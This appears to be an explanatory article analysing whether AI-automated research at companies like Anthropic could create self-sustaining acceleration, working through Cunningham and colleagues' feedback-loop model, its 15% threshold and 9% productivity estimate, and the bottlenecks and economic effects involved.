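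The ratio fluctuates because Anthropic orders most of its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, based on what it expects to earn. When demand exceeds what it has ordered, it rents extra capacity at short notice for a significantly higher price. It spent $5 billion on this in the third quarter. The full cycle from revenue to chips to better models to more revenue probably takes well over a year.

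Research and customers also compete for the same chips. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had available. Serving customers brings in revenue to buy more chips, and research improves future models, but with its existing chips the company can only do more of one by doing less of the other.

Much of the computing power used for research runs experiments rather than robot inventors. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experimental training and 10% to the final training of models it released.

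No AI company has published how much it spends on running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI systems writing code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This is hard to interpret without the starting share, because the increase could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

### How much of the research AI does

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed. Its 22 authors include academic researchers and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the company has since put it at more than 90% for September.

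Code is only part of research, and generating a lot of it doesn't show that research goes faster. Anthropic's newer index is more relevant because it tracks the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The rise is very steep, but Anthropic compiles the index about itself and used its own models to make the ratings. If the 74% that still needs people includes the weak links that limit the overall pace, research could speed up much less than the index suggests.

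There is also some evidence about AI's judgement. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Its 2025 models made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. However, Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

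### A diagram of the loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a diagram in which each arrow runs from an input to something it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, so the general test of a loop's strength applies to the diagram.

The central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Training a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about 1/700 as much computing power in 2026 as in 2019. In the software loop, also called the core loop, more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps find still more efficient algorithms.

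In the economic loops, more capable AI raises output, which pays for computing power and data. Companies use some of the computing power to run experiments and AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms. They use the rest to train the next model, which makes it more capable even if nobody improves an algorithm. A company could therefore have a self-amplifying loop without any automated research, just by selling better models and using the revenue to train bigger ones.

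"Output" in the diagram can mean a whole country's output or a single company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the company version of the loop is already operating. This version assumes that a growing company can buy more chips without driving up their price. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals suggest that this assumption is starting to fail, although short rentals normally cost more than long ones.

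They leave measuring the economic loops for later work, partly because these loops are slower. Their two headline numbers, 15% and 9%, describe only the core loop.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. The core loop sustains an acceleration if a one-point rise in this index makes research at least 15% more productive.

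The 15% comes from estimates of the returns to research and of the effect of better algorithms on the index. Cunningham and colleagues set the returns at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing power of AI companies. Across past models, 1% more computing power in training goes with a score about 0.065 points higher, and they assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

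The loop keeps going only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by 1%, because with returns of 1, that extra effort produces another 1% gain in efficiency. At that rate, a full point must raise research effort by 1 ÷ 0.065, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

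The 9% is an estimate of the productivity gain per point so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies from that time found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, each point added about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

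### How fragile the two numbers are

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list differ widely. The next table shows the threshold for each estimate, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain in research needed per index point |
| --- | --- | --- |
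| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% would be enough.

The 9% is probably too high. It relies on engineers' impressions of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. The survey of Anthropic's engineers also appeared in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, but the calculation used a different model's score.

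Engineers' time is also only one input to research. If computing power makes up the other two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, making engineers four times as productive multiplies research effort by only 1.6, an increase of 3% per point.

However, the 9% is an average over 16 points, and recent points have probably added more. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

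The core loop is probably still too weak for self-amplifying growth, but nobody knows by how much. Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but think gains from newer systems are likely approaching it.

The economic loop could matter a good deal. In the model, training computing raises the index as much as better algorithms do, so a company's computing budget would also have to grow by about 15% per point for this loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, an average of 18% per point over the same 16 points. Its spending on research computing grew by 10% per point.

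A core loop at 9% and an economic loop at 10% would each fall below the threshold alone but exceed it together. With the core loop at 3%, the two together would fall short. This arithmetic is very rough, because the periods match only loosely and not all the growth in Anthropic's spending came from better models. But it shows that the 9% alone isn't enough to tell whether AI progress will accelerate while companies are still buying more chips.

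### Computing power and human judgement as bottlenecks

The case for a dramatic acceleration is mostly about what would happen once AI did all AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading company's computing power could then support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. Using Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research, they find that progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

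That result assumes the returns stay the same and that nothing else holds research back. Chan and colleagues treat the need for computing power as an open problem, because nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the largest models grow.

Better algorithms may also be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once they exceed what the available training compute can exploit. An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would then gain little from the excellent algorithms it found. The estimate that 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points comes from a period when companies were rapidly adding chips, so it may be too high for a loop that adds none.

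Uneven progress could also limit the loop to a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training requires two steps that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one step need almost no computing power but can't improve the other, training becomes at most twice as efficient.

AI seems most likely to help with steps where it can easily check the result, such as making code run faster. A choice of new model design is harder to check, and human judgement may remain scarce there for longest. Even an excellent design takes time to test, because training a leading model can take three months or more.

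Forecasts from people close to the subject differ a lot. In a small study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, since AI could learn to do all the research without making progress three times as fast. The 2025 study also predates most of the automation described above.

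### Faster AI and faster economic growth

An acceleration in AI research might hardly affect the rest of the economy at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help to produce goods and services. Only narrow capabilities are part of the core loop. AI could keep getting better at optimising code and proving theorems while staying mediocre at work where it gets little data or can't easily tell whether it succeeded.

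They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but a narrow one could still spread. An AI system optimizing only for test performance might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any kind of work.

AI has had little visible effect on GDP so far. Cunningham and colleagues describe its measured contribution as small relative to what AI can do. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. An output gain of less than 0.3% a year would be hard to detect in national statistics.

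GDP misses some of the benefit. When researchers asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots, the answers implied a value well above what the companies earn. But companies can't buy chips with the value that people enjoy for free, so it adds nothing to the economic loop.

The loop inside AI companies doesn't yet depend on faster growth in the rest of the economy, because the companies are still small enough to grow quickly by taking a larger share of what other firms already spend. The latest annualised revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI total about $130 billion, less than half a percent of US output. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has typically tripled each year. If these two companies kept tripling their revenue for four more years, they would earn over $10 trillion a year, about a third of current US output. Well before then, their customers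 would have to become much more productive to keep paying for more chips.
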